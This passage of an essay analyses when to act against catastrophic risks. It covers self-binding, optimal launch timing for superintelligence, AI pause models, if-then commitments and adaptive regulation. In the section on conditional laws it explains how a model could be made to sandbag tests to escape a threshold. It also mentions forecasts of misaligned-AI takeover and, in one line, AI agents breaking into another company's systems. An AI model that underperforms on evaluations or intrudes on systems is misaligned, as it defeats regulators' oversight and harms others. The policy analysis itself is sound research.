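An owner who can't rely on himself to follow a plan might make the plan impossible to change. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) uses several puzzles about endless choices to show why the ability to bind oneself matters. In one, God offers a man each evening two more days in Heaven later if he spends the next day in Hell. He accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

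In one puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any particular piece is better than leaving it, whatever she does about the others, because one piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she takes them all and God expels her.

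Eve can avoid expulsion by irrevocably committing herself to take only the first million pieces. A plan to take one more would always be better, but this one still gives her a good result. Merely intending to stop isn't enough, because she will still have a reason to take the next piece when she reaches it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. They blame her expulsion on her inability to bind herself. They reject the idea that a series of rational choices can be irrational as a whole, a view Tenenbaum and Raffman later defended.

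This conclusion assumes that the choices don't influence one another. If Eve expects that taking one piece will lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it will lead her to refuse them, she should refuse. Governments are often closer to this case, because one postponement can set a precedent for the next. An estimate of the harm from a delay should then include the harm from the later delays it makes more likely.

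Binding suits Landesman's trust particularly well, because the founder can write a closing date into its terms. But a fixed date prevents the trustees from using what they learn later. White reports that Quinn wanted a plan to remain binding only if it had correctly anticipated the facts. Under that rule, the trustees could change the date if the disease became curable, but not just because another year of interest looked attractive.

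### Settling for good enough

When there is no best option, people have to accept one that they could improve on. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a case in which God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a life approaches an upper limit as the life gets longer, a very long life comes close to the best possible result. If the value rises without limit, no lifespan comes close, and all anyone can say is that a longer life is better than a shorter one.

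The same is true of the wine. Suppose that after $t$ years it has reached $t/(t+10)$ of its highest possible quality. Waiting 90 years gives 90 percent of that quality, and waiting 990 years gives 99 percent, so stopping early loses little. If the quality has no limit, the drinker needs some other standard. The owner of the company that grows by 5 percent forever could insist on at least an even chance of being paid, which means selling by year 35 if the hazard rate is 2 percent a year. But maximising the expected price gives no reason to choose an even chance over some other minimum.

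According to Budolfson, Andreou thinks the self-torturer should choose a setting from the best category, even though he will prefer the next setting to the one he chooses. Budolfson objects that this advice is hard to follow. The man has never lived with so much pain or money, so he can't tell at the start which settings belong in the best category. Budolfson advises him to continue until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop.

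Budolfson describes a game in which someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000. Each day the player may stop or stay in. A player who stays in receives $10,000 if the number drawn is higher than the day's number, and otherwise loses $100. The player should stay in until the first loss, because finding out it is too late costs only $100.

This advice is dangerous when going too far is expensive. Suppose that the first loss ends the game and wipes out all previous winnings. A player who plans to stop after $T$ days has expected winnings of

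$$10{,}000\,T\left(1-\frac{T}{1000}\right)$$

This is highest at $T = 500$, so the player should stop after day 500, even though they have made money every day until then and seen no sign of danger. A government approaching an unknown threshold is in much the same position if the only clear sign of crossing it would be the catastrophe.

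## The best date for going ahead with a dangerous technology

The choices so far have mostly been about when to act against a danger. If the choice is instead when to launch a dangerous technology, launching is the irreversible step and delay is the precaution. But delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as disease or war, that the technology might protect them from.

### The launch rule

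Suppose that launching in year $t$ causes a catastrophe with probability $p(t)$, which safety research gradually lowers. Until the launch, people also face a background hazard rate $m$ from everything else, and a successful launch removes it. The chance that all goes well is

$$e^{-mt}\,[1-p(t)]$$

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year adds more to the chance of a safe launch than the background hazard takes away. If $-p'(t)$ is the speed at which the launch risk falls, the best date is the one at which

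$$-p'(t) = m\,[1-p(t)]$$

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent now and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, and the background hazard is 1 percent a year. The first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by 2 percentage points, while the background hazard adds about 0.8 points to the total risk, so waiting is better. After 7.9 years the launch risk is 8.7 percent. Another year of waiting would lower the launch risk by about 0.9 points and add about the same amount through the background hazard, so this is the time to launch.

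| Year of launch | Launch risk | Chance of reaching the launch | Chance that all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 13.1% | 96.1% | 83.5% |
| 7.9 | 8.7% | 92.4% | 84.4% |
| 12 | 5.6% | 88.7% | 83.7% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 81.9% | 79.9% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 60.7% | 60.6% |

Launching in any year from 4 to 12 gives a result within a percentage point of the best. But waiting 20 years is no better than launching at once, even though the launch itself would be much safer by then.

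If the launch risk always falls at the same proportional rate $r$ (0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year), the rule becomes simpler. It is best to launch once the risk is down to

$$p^* = \frac{m}{m+r}$$

The starting risk doesn't appear in this formula. People should wait longer to launch a more dangerous technology, but they should launch it at the same level of risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent instead of 20, the best delay is 16.6 years, and the launch risk is again 8.7 percent.

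The rule assumes that everyone knows in advance how fast the risk will fall. If tests in the meantime might show whether the technology is safe, waiting also has option value.

### Which background hazard to use

In 2021, Damon Binder published a minimal model of this kind for when to deploy superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes the model as a trade-off between a background risk that accumulates over time and a one-off risk from the launch. The best date meets the condition derived above: the chance of a safe launch is rising at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard.

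The best date depends heavily on what counts as background hazard. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival counts only events that could end it, while someone who cares about their own survival also counts cancer and car accidents. In the table, the launch risk again starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Background hazard per year | Launch risk at the best date | Best delay |
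|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (an average person's risk of dying) | 19% | 5 months |
| 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |

People who agree on every fact about the technology can therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it. Better safety methods can make this disagreement more dangerous. Suppose a new method cuts the launch risk from 25 to 15 percent. A government that fears for its own survival and faces a hazard of 2.5 percent a year would wait at 25 percent but launch at 15. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would still want to wait until the risk was below 1 percent.

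The model also implies that people should eventually launch if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, because waiting forever would be fatal. This holds however dangerous the launch is, provided it has some chance of success, but not if people can bring the background hazard towards zero by other means.

### Superintelligence as surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses an average person's risk of dying as the background hazard. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to a heart operation that might kill the patient at once, when the disease will kill them soon anyway, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

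He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $p$, it raises life expectancy when

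$$(1-p)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any $p$ below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent cut-off comes almost entirely from the 35-fold gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33 percent. The 97 percent figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the cut-off falls to about 44 percent.

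The alternative of never launching matters as well. When people can launch later, Bostrom's assumptions make it best to launch once the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly risk of dying before the launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the risk after a successful one (1/1400). If safety never improves, $r$ is zero and the formula gives 97 percent again. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, it gives 19 percent. So the 97 percent figure is a reason to prefer launching now to never launching, but it isn't a reason to launch now if next year's launch would be safer.

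*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
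| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, while rates in between favour the longest delays. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, because a year of waiting lowers the launch risk by only half a percentage point while 2.5 percent of people die. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it reaches 1 percent in less than two years, and waiting longer can reduce it only slightly.

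Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also includes a version in which extra years of life gradually lose value. It discounts the future at 3 percent and makes life after the launch twice as good. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. After that delay, launching still carries about a 21 percent chance of catastrophe.

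People of different ages should also want different dates. The formula above implies that someone with 10 years left to live should launch once the risk falls to 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the first should wait about four months and the second almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old or ill, would bring the best date forward.

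### A short pause just before the launch

The models above assume that safety improves at a steady rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that safety progress will be much faster once artificial general intelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress then slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

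In one scenario, the system already exists and the launch risk falls by 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lasts until progress slows to 5 percent a year and cuts the risk to about 26 percent. The best pause is less than four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent.

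This is the basis for the paper's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The first half is as important as the second. If the system would otherwise take ten years to arrive and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best course in the model is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. That result depends on the assumption that safety research is far less productive before the system exists, and the rates used are illustrative rather than measured. It also depends on people pausing, which may be hard if rivals are close behind.

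Testing the system as safety work proceeds, and launching when the results are good enough, is a better strategy than choosing a fixed pause. Testing doesn't always lengthen the wait. In one scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The outcome is still better because people launch safe systems sooner and hold back dangerous ones.

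Research on ageing partly reduces the need to hurry, because a long delay becomes more attractive if people can live longer without superintelligence. In the model, if ordinary medicine cures ageing as soon as the system exists, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't recommend a particular policy, and it lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, an early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, or development might move to places where developers are less careful. A pause might also never end. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, each new group will have a reason to extend it.

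### Future generations and people's own wishes

On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, the deaths during a delay are terrible, but unlike extinction, they don't prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper on the subject found that even very long delays can be right if they lower existential risk. At a background hazard of 0.01 percent a year, waiting 50 years reduces humanity's chance of survival by about half a percentage point. If the future could last for millions of years, the wait is worthwhile whenever it lowers the launch risk by more than half a point.

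This argument for patience depends on the estimate of the background hazard. Bostrom expects existential risk from technologies other than AI to rise. If that risk reached 1 percent a year, even someone who took the impersonal view would launch at a risk of 8.7 percent.

Most of the criticism in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about its person-affecting view. Jan Kulveit objects that the paper combines this view with a very narrow account of what is good for people. He argues that people alive today also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a count of life-years leaves out. He adds that a surgeon asks what the patient wants before operating. He expects people to quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up, despite its disclaimers.

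Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also said that analysing the surgery's trade-offs can inform patients' choices without taking the decision away from them.

Kulveit's objection is right, but it changes the 97 percent less than one might expect. Suppose that each person values humanity's survival as much as $X$ extra years of their own life. The cut-off for launching now rather than never is then

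$$\frac{1360}{1400+X}$$

It falls to one half only if $X$ is 1,320 years. Ignoring people's other wishes affects the result less than assuming that they value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years.

Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake everything on very small chances of immortality. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a technology has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone and, if it doesn't, a 1 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 99 percent chance of changing nothing. It would still raise life expectancy, because a small chance of an enormous prize dominates the average, as in the St. Petersburg game. Someone who finds this conclusion absurd has a reason to distrust the 97 percent figure as well.

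A commenter who defended the paper doubted that most people care very strongly about the distant future. The commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. This is evidence that people don't give future generations overwhelming weight, but not that they give them none.

### How much more consumption is worth

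Superintelligence might also make people much richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how much risk of extinction this would justify. The answer depends on relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, which is higher when the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer.

In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, so a 1 percent risk of losing that year is as bad as losing about 6 percent of annual consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so at first the AI is worth using. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the risk then offsets the gain.

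When $\gamma$ is 1, this takes 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. When $\gamma$ is 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they shouldn't start at all, for either value of $\gamma$.

In Jones's second model, all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting if the alternative is never adopting AI. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

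| $\gamma$ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate directly offsets the chance of dying in a catastrophe. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mainly on medicine, both in this model and in Bostrom's.

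Caring more about the future doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. With infinite consumption and $\gamma$ at 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen lives, the lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation gains too.

But Jones leaves out the possibility of delaying AI to make it safer, which matters most when people discount the future very little. In the case that gave 91 percent, if the risk fell by 10 percent a year, people following the launch rule would wait until it was below 5 percent. Future generations would still get nearly all the benefit.

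### Risk per month and risk per step

Slowing down is safer only for some kinds of risk. A company that has built a dangerous AI system runs a risk, called state hazard, for every month it operates the system. It runs a separate risk, called step hazard, each time it trains a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard depends on how far the technology advances, not how fast, so a company that takes twice as long to make the same progress faces the same total step hazard and more state hazard. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

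A slowdown therefore reduces the total risk only if people use the time to learn something. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, which lasts 18 months at full speed. If safety research achieves nothing, one set of limits on research extends this period to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

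When safety research does work, the value of a short pause, per month, is

$$gA - w$$

where $A$ is the total hazard still ahead, $g$ is the rate at which research during the pause lowers it, and $w$ is the hazard of keeping the current system running. This is the launch rule again, with gains in safety on one side and exposure on the other. At the start of the period, $A$ is 1.386, $g$ is 0.086 a month and $w$ is only 0.002, so each month of pause removes about 0.117 of hazard. By month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the current system is already dangerous and little progress remains to be made safer.

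### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

Proposals for slowing AI often cap the risk in any month and also limit the delay so that a rival doesn't overtake the leading country. Gan asks when a government can stay within both limits without knowing how productive safety research is.

The main scenario sets two limits: the combined hazard from three companies may not exceed 0.049 a month, and no milestone may come more than 12 months late. Without any safety research, operating the final system would carry a hazard about 57 times as high as the first limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

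One policy that can work is to learn first. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. At the productivity the scenario assumes, it is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development.

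The added safety means customers get no benefit from the company's AI for 30 months and lose 13 percent of its value to them over five years. If the government can be sure that safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a version with 7.5 months of learning reduces that loss to 4.1 percent and leaves an 8 percent risk. Evidence about whether safety research works is therefore valuable even before the research makes any system safer.

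The ceiling alone gives less protection than it seems to. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. The learn-first policy is much safer because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Gan also compares a 12-month pause at the start with a later one, this time moving only the computing power used for capability research to safety. If safety research is equally productive throughout and early findings still apply to later systems, pausing at once is best and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research becomes three times as productive as the systems improve, and half of what researchers know at the start no longer applies at the end, the best pause starts after 9.2 months and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. A later pause can also fail to keep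 within the ceiling, because it cannot change the months that have already exceeded it.

Gan's early pause conflicts less than it seems to with the advice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to hurry first and pause late. His period begins when AI can already automate software engineering, so the pause would come after most of the rush that Bostrom recommends. Gan and Bostrom do disagree about whether researchers must have the final system to learn most of what they need.

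Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year that a rival would need to catch up from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from data. He derives the productivity of safety research from the group's view that strict outside safety checks would lower the risk to about 40 percent, which he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. He also cites much lower forecasts of the risk, one giving a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Starting from a lower risk shrinks the 75 and the 8 percent, but it doesn't change how productive safety research has to be, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A government that kept the original ceiling would find it easier to meet.

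## Triggers, speed limits and revisable steps

The best launch dates in these models depend on guesses about how fast safety research will lower the risk. A government that distrusts these guesses can, instead of setting a date, decide now which observation will make it act, limit how fast a technology grows, or take a moderate step and adjust it later.

### If-then commitments

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off an agreed intervention. The best-known triggers for AI are if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

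Karnofsky's main example is a model that can guide an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. The commitment applies if the model would give such a person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent. The developer may release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get this help, and may keep it at all only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it.

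People who expect such a model next year can accept this commitment because they expect it to produce safeguards soon, and people who never expect one can accept it because they expect it to require little more than some testing. In terms of the inequality $p > C/L$, the developer puts off most of the cost $C$ until a test has raised the probability $p$.

Much then depends on the test. Nobody can safely run the most direct one, which would be to give amateurs the model and see whether they could make and release a weapon. Researchers could have amateurs do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024 most testers used much easier tests, such as questions about biology. These can rule out the danger more convincingly than they can confirm it, because a model that does badly on them probably can't replace an expert adviser, but one that does well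 may still be harmless.

Karnofsky suggests making the safeguards mandatory when tests show that the dangerous ability is near, which leaves a buffer. The lead-time rule gives a rough size for the buffer. If the ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take a year to build, the developer has to start building them at an eighth of the dangerous level. If the developer tests only every four months, the ability may have doubled since the last test, so the trigger has to be at a sixteenth. Any further delay in detection means the trigger has to be lower still.

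*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that this amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. A large enough buffer answers the objection, but only if people know roughly where the brink is and which abilities come before it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the buffer is large enough. Karnofsky concedes that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous ability, since better prompting, extra training or new tools may bring out abilities the testers missed. He also thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

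### Laws that take effect on a condition

A legislature can write the same kind of condition into law. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that politicians pass laws now for several futures and let events determine which take effect. If AI destroys many jobs, for example, one set of laws would raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich. If employment grows, a different set would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. For catastrophic risks, he suggests that legislators consider banning some models or uses outright once the technology reaches a certain point. One such use is letting AI build its own biological agents in an automated laboratory.

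Skladany thinks voluntary if-then commitments are inadequate because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties, and let companies decide how much safety is enough. A conditional law would fix all three problems. Companies would also know in advance what rules they will face, which answers part of Rinehart's worry about uncertainty.

Leicht doubts such laws would work in practice, because nobody can yet measure AI well enough to write the condition. If an expert panel decides when the law applies, companies can't predict its decision. If the law names particular tests, developers can train their models to get the desired scores. They could also escape the law by making a capable model do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

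His point about manipulation is strongest for a single hard threshold. Suppose a company has to spend $100 million on safeguards once its model scores above 50 on some test. If its model would score 51, the company can save $100 million by making the model look a point or two worse. If the required spending instead rises by $2 million for every point, hiding two points saves only $4 million. Skladany recommends sliding scales like this alongside triggers, though he doesn't propose them as a defence against cheating. They don't help against a company that hides most of a model's ability, so the government would still need its own testers and access to the models.

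Leicht's other objection is political. Lawmakers want to show voters that they have dealt with a problem, but a conditional law does nothing at first and may never do anything. He thinks this is acceptable for issues that voters ignore, but AI is no longer one of them. A legislature could, however, combine the condition with duties that start at once, such as reporting incidents or letting outsiders test new models. Lawmakers would then have something to show for their vote, and the government would get the measurements it needs to judge whether the condition has been met.

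The proposal still requires legislators to foresee the possible futures. Skladany's employment laws are easy to imagine because governments already measure jobs and know what unemployment benefits do. Writing a law for a danger that nobody has seen is much harder, and an event that meets none of the conditions would not trigger any of the laws.

### Learning by doing and by waiting

A speed limit restricts how much a technology can grow in each period. Gan's risk ceiling limits the hazard in any month, whereas a speed limit applies to something easier to observe, such as how widely companies have deployed the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) works out when such a limit is the best policy.

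In their model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up, which is risky because nobody can scale it back down. They may also learn by waiting instead of scaling it up, which delays the benefits. The two ways of learning can interact, as when a side effect appears only after several years of widespread use.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being beneficial and is otherwise harmful. Each unit deployed produces a gain of 1 a year if the technology is beneficial, or causes a loss of 2 a year if it is harmful. A company can deploy 1 unit or 10, and can't withdraw any of them. Deploying 1 unit for a year reveals whether the technology is beneficial, while waiting a year without deploying any has only a 50 percent chance of revealing this. The table gives the public's expected gain over five years.

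| Choice in the first year | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Deploy 10 units | 20.0 |
| Deploy none, then try 1 unit if still unsure | 27.6 |
| Deploy 1 unit, then 10 if the technology is beneficial | 30.8 |

The public does best if the company starts small. But if the company receives all the benefits and bears only a tenth of the harm, it expects to gain 38 by deploying 10 units at once and 32.6 by starting small, so it deploys all 10. The regulator can give the public its best result by limiting the company to 1 unit in the first year and lifting the limit if the news is good.

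Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit, because it changes with what the regulator learns. The regulator sets the limit at the speed it would choose if it were scaling up the technology itself. The company can go at any speed up to the limit.

### What the two theorems say

The regulator in this model doesn't know what the company has privately learned or exactly how much risk it wants to take. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their first theorem that no tax, fixed cap or more complicated rule can give the public a better guarantee across all these possibilities than the adaptive speed limit.

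The proof compares the limit with the worst case, in which the company knows no more than the regulator and no rule can do better than having the regulator choose the path itself. A company that always goes as fast as the limit allows follows that path. If it goes more slowly, it gives up gains, presumably because it has learned something discouraging or wants to see more evidence. The company is more willing to gamble than the public, so if caution is worthwhile for the company, it is worthwhile for the public too. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the result the regulator would have achieved alone.

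The second theorem concerns time-consistency. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both gives the best guarantee and leaves the regulator with reason to follow it later. At every date, a regulator acting on what it knows by then would choose the limit that the rule sets. The rule already allows for new evidence to change the limit.

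Other rules can give the same guarantee at the start but fail this condition. Suppose a regulator uses the same limit but charges the company for stopping short of it. Once the technology is under way, the regulator would rather drop the charge, because a company that stops early may be protecting the public from a danger only the company can see. The company could anticipate this, so the original rule would not be credible.

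These results depend on several assumptions. The regulator must be able to observe the scale of the technology, enforce the limit absolutely, and know how the public values each outcome. There must be only one company, so that nobody can overtake it. The company must also lose at least something when the technology is harmful, because a company that profited from the harmful technology would go as fast as the limit allowed. The public would then be no worse off than if the regulator had chosen the path alone, but it would gain nothing from what the company knew.

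The guarantee also concerns only the worst case, so another rule may do better on average if a regulator has good information about a particular company. Time-consistency here means that a regulator who wants what is best for the public has no reason to abandon the limit. It doesn't protect the limit from lobbying or from a new government that values growth more.

The model can include safety research by letting a harmful technology become safe over time, which takes longer at larger scales. The best rule is still an adaptive speed limit, and slower growth becomes more valuable because it allows more time to make the technology safe as well as to learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit for AI should be. In June 2026 they judged the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and people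 had learned a great deal from scaling. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

### Taking a moderate step first

A government can also act now, at moderate cost, and revise the policy as it learns. In the earlier example of option value, full prevention cost 20, a catastrophe cost 400, and waiting cost $2 + 38h$ on average, where $h$ is the chance that a real danger strikes during the wait. Now suppose that a partial measure costs 3 and halves $h$. The expected cost becomes

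$$3 + 2 + 19h = 5 + 19h$$

This is lower than the cost of waiting if $h$ is above about 16 percent, and lower than the cost of full prevention if $h$ is below about 79 percent. If the catastrophe would cost 4,000, the partial measure is best only when $h$ is between about 1.5 and 7.5 percent. A moderate first step therefore suits a wide range of risks, but when the possible loss is very large, full prevention is justified at a much lower $h$.

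Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992) made a similar comparison for the climate in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*. They considered two options for 1992 to 2002, either moderate cuts in emissions by saving energy or aggressive cuts by also switching to other fuels. After 2002, countries would follow the cheapest policy that kept warming below a chosen limit.

Whether the moderate or the aggressive start is cheaper over the whole period depends on that limit and on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. If doubling the concentration warms the planet by 2.5°C, the moderate start is cheaper for any limit above 2.1°C. If doubling causes 4.5°C of warming, the moderate start is cheaper only for limits above 2.9°C. For stricter limits, the aggressive start is cheaper because ten years of moderate cuts leave too much to do later.

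Governments have since adopted a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of the warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide is about 3°C. According to this model, the aggressive start would have cost less. That conclusion relies on knowledge nobody had in 1992, but it shows that a moderate step can be too small even when people can revise it later.

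### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most successful case of a revised first step. When countries signed it in September 1987, scientists had known about the Antarctic ozone hole for two years but had not established its cause. The treaty froze the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals under suspicion, at 1986 levels and scheduled a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s.

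Halving CFC emissions would only have slowed the accumulation, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century. But the treaty required countries to review the limits at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. It also let them tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying the treaty again. In 1990, after the evidence against CFCs had become much stronger, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they changed the deadline for rich countries to 1996.

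The first step was useful even though the limits were too weak. It gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, and it created the meetings and panels through which countries later tightened the rules. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to reduce those too.

The Montreal Protocol had advantages that AI policy lacks. Regulators could name the chemicals and count the tonnes, few companies produced them, and a CFC molecule did the same damage in 1992 as in 1987. A limit on computing power can go out of date within a few years, so the treaty's reviews are probably easier for AI policy to copy than its limits.

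### When revising is costly

Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar at Duke University, has long studied rules of this kind. Wiener (2020) describes how risk management has shifted from single decisions to sequences of decisions in which regulators learn along the way. The more recent *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. It also warns that companies and users may respond to a rule by evading or opposing it, so regulators should prepare to cope with a risk as well as prevent it.

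Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, distinguish two ways a rule can adapt. In planned adaptation, the regulator has to act again, as with American air quality standards, which it must review every five years. In intrinsic adaptation, the rule adjusts without a new decision, as when a carbon market in the north-eastern United States releases extra emission permits once the price gets high enough. Automatic adjustment is faster, but a planned review can change more of the rule.

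They offer a short series of questions for choosing between these. If the benefits and costs of a rule are unlikely to change much, a fixed rule is enough. If they are likely to change and regulators already have the data to set thresholds, the rule should adjust automatically. If regulators don't yet have the data, the choice depends on whether political opposition would block any revision, because a planned review would then be of little use. For AI, the lack of data favours planned reviews, but Leicht's account of the politics gives reason to doubt that legislators would act on them promptly.

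Revising rules can also discourage investment by the companies that must follow them. Nielson (2023) argues that rules that are hard to change have an overlooked benefit. Regulators often depend on private companies to invest in new technology, and companies invest more when they expect the rules to last long enough for them to recover their money. A developer might not build an expensive secure data centre, for instance, if next year's rules could make it useless.

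The best interval between revisions balances these costs against the harm from an outdated rule. Suppose each revision costs $K$, including the disruption to companies, and that the yearly harm from an outdated rule grows by $a$ for each year since the last revision. Revising every $n$ years then costs an average of $K/n + an/2$ a year, which is lowest when

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{a}}$$

If $K$ is 16 and $a$ is 2, the best interval is four years. If the technology changes so fast that $a$ is 8, the interval falls to two years. If companies' lost investment raises $K$ to 64 while $a$ stays at 2, it rises to eight. Faster change therefore justifies more frequent revision, but not proportionally, since the interval only halves when rules become outdated four times as fast. The formula ignores the risk of catastrophe, which would justify revising a rule immediately if someone discovered that it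 failed to cover a serious danger.

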